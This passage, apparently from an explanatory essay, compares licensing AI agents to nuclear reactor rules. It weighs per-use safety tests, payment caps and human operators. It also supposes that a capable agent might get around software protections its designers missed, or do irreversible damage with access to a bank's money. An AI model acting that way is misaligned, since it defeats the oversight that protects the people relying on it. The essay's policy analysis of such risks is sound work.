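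The test would have to apply to each use of an agent rather than to the model. Sumner's agents worked on a separate copy of Bun that the public could not download as a finished release, and a mistake by Sumner during those 11 days would mostly have wasted time and money. The same model with authority to move a bank's money could do irreversible damage within seconds, so safety would depend on either a person or strict limits outside the model, such as a cap on payments.

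Two parts of the reactor rule would be hard to copy. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and calculate how hot the fuel will get. Nobody can yet produce a comparable list for an agent with wide access to the internet. The nuclear regulator also refused to let applicants rely on software alone to show that human error could not defeat a plant's protections. An agent's protections are mostly software, and a capable agent might find a way around them that its designers missed. A company could make a convincing case for an agent with narrow permissions and reversible actions, but probably not for the most powerful agents with broad access. A licensed operator would not make up for the lack of a convincing case if the agent acts faster than the operator can follow.
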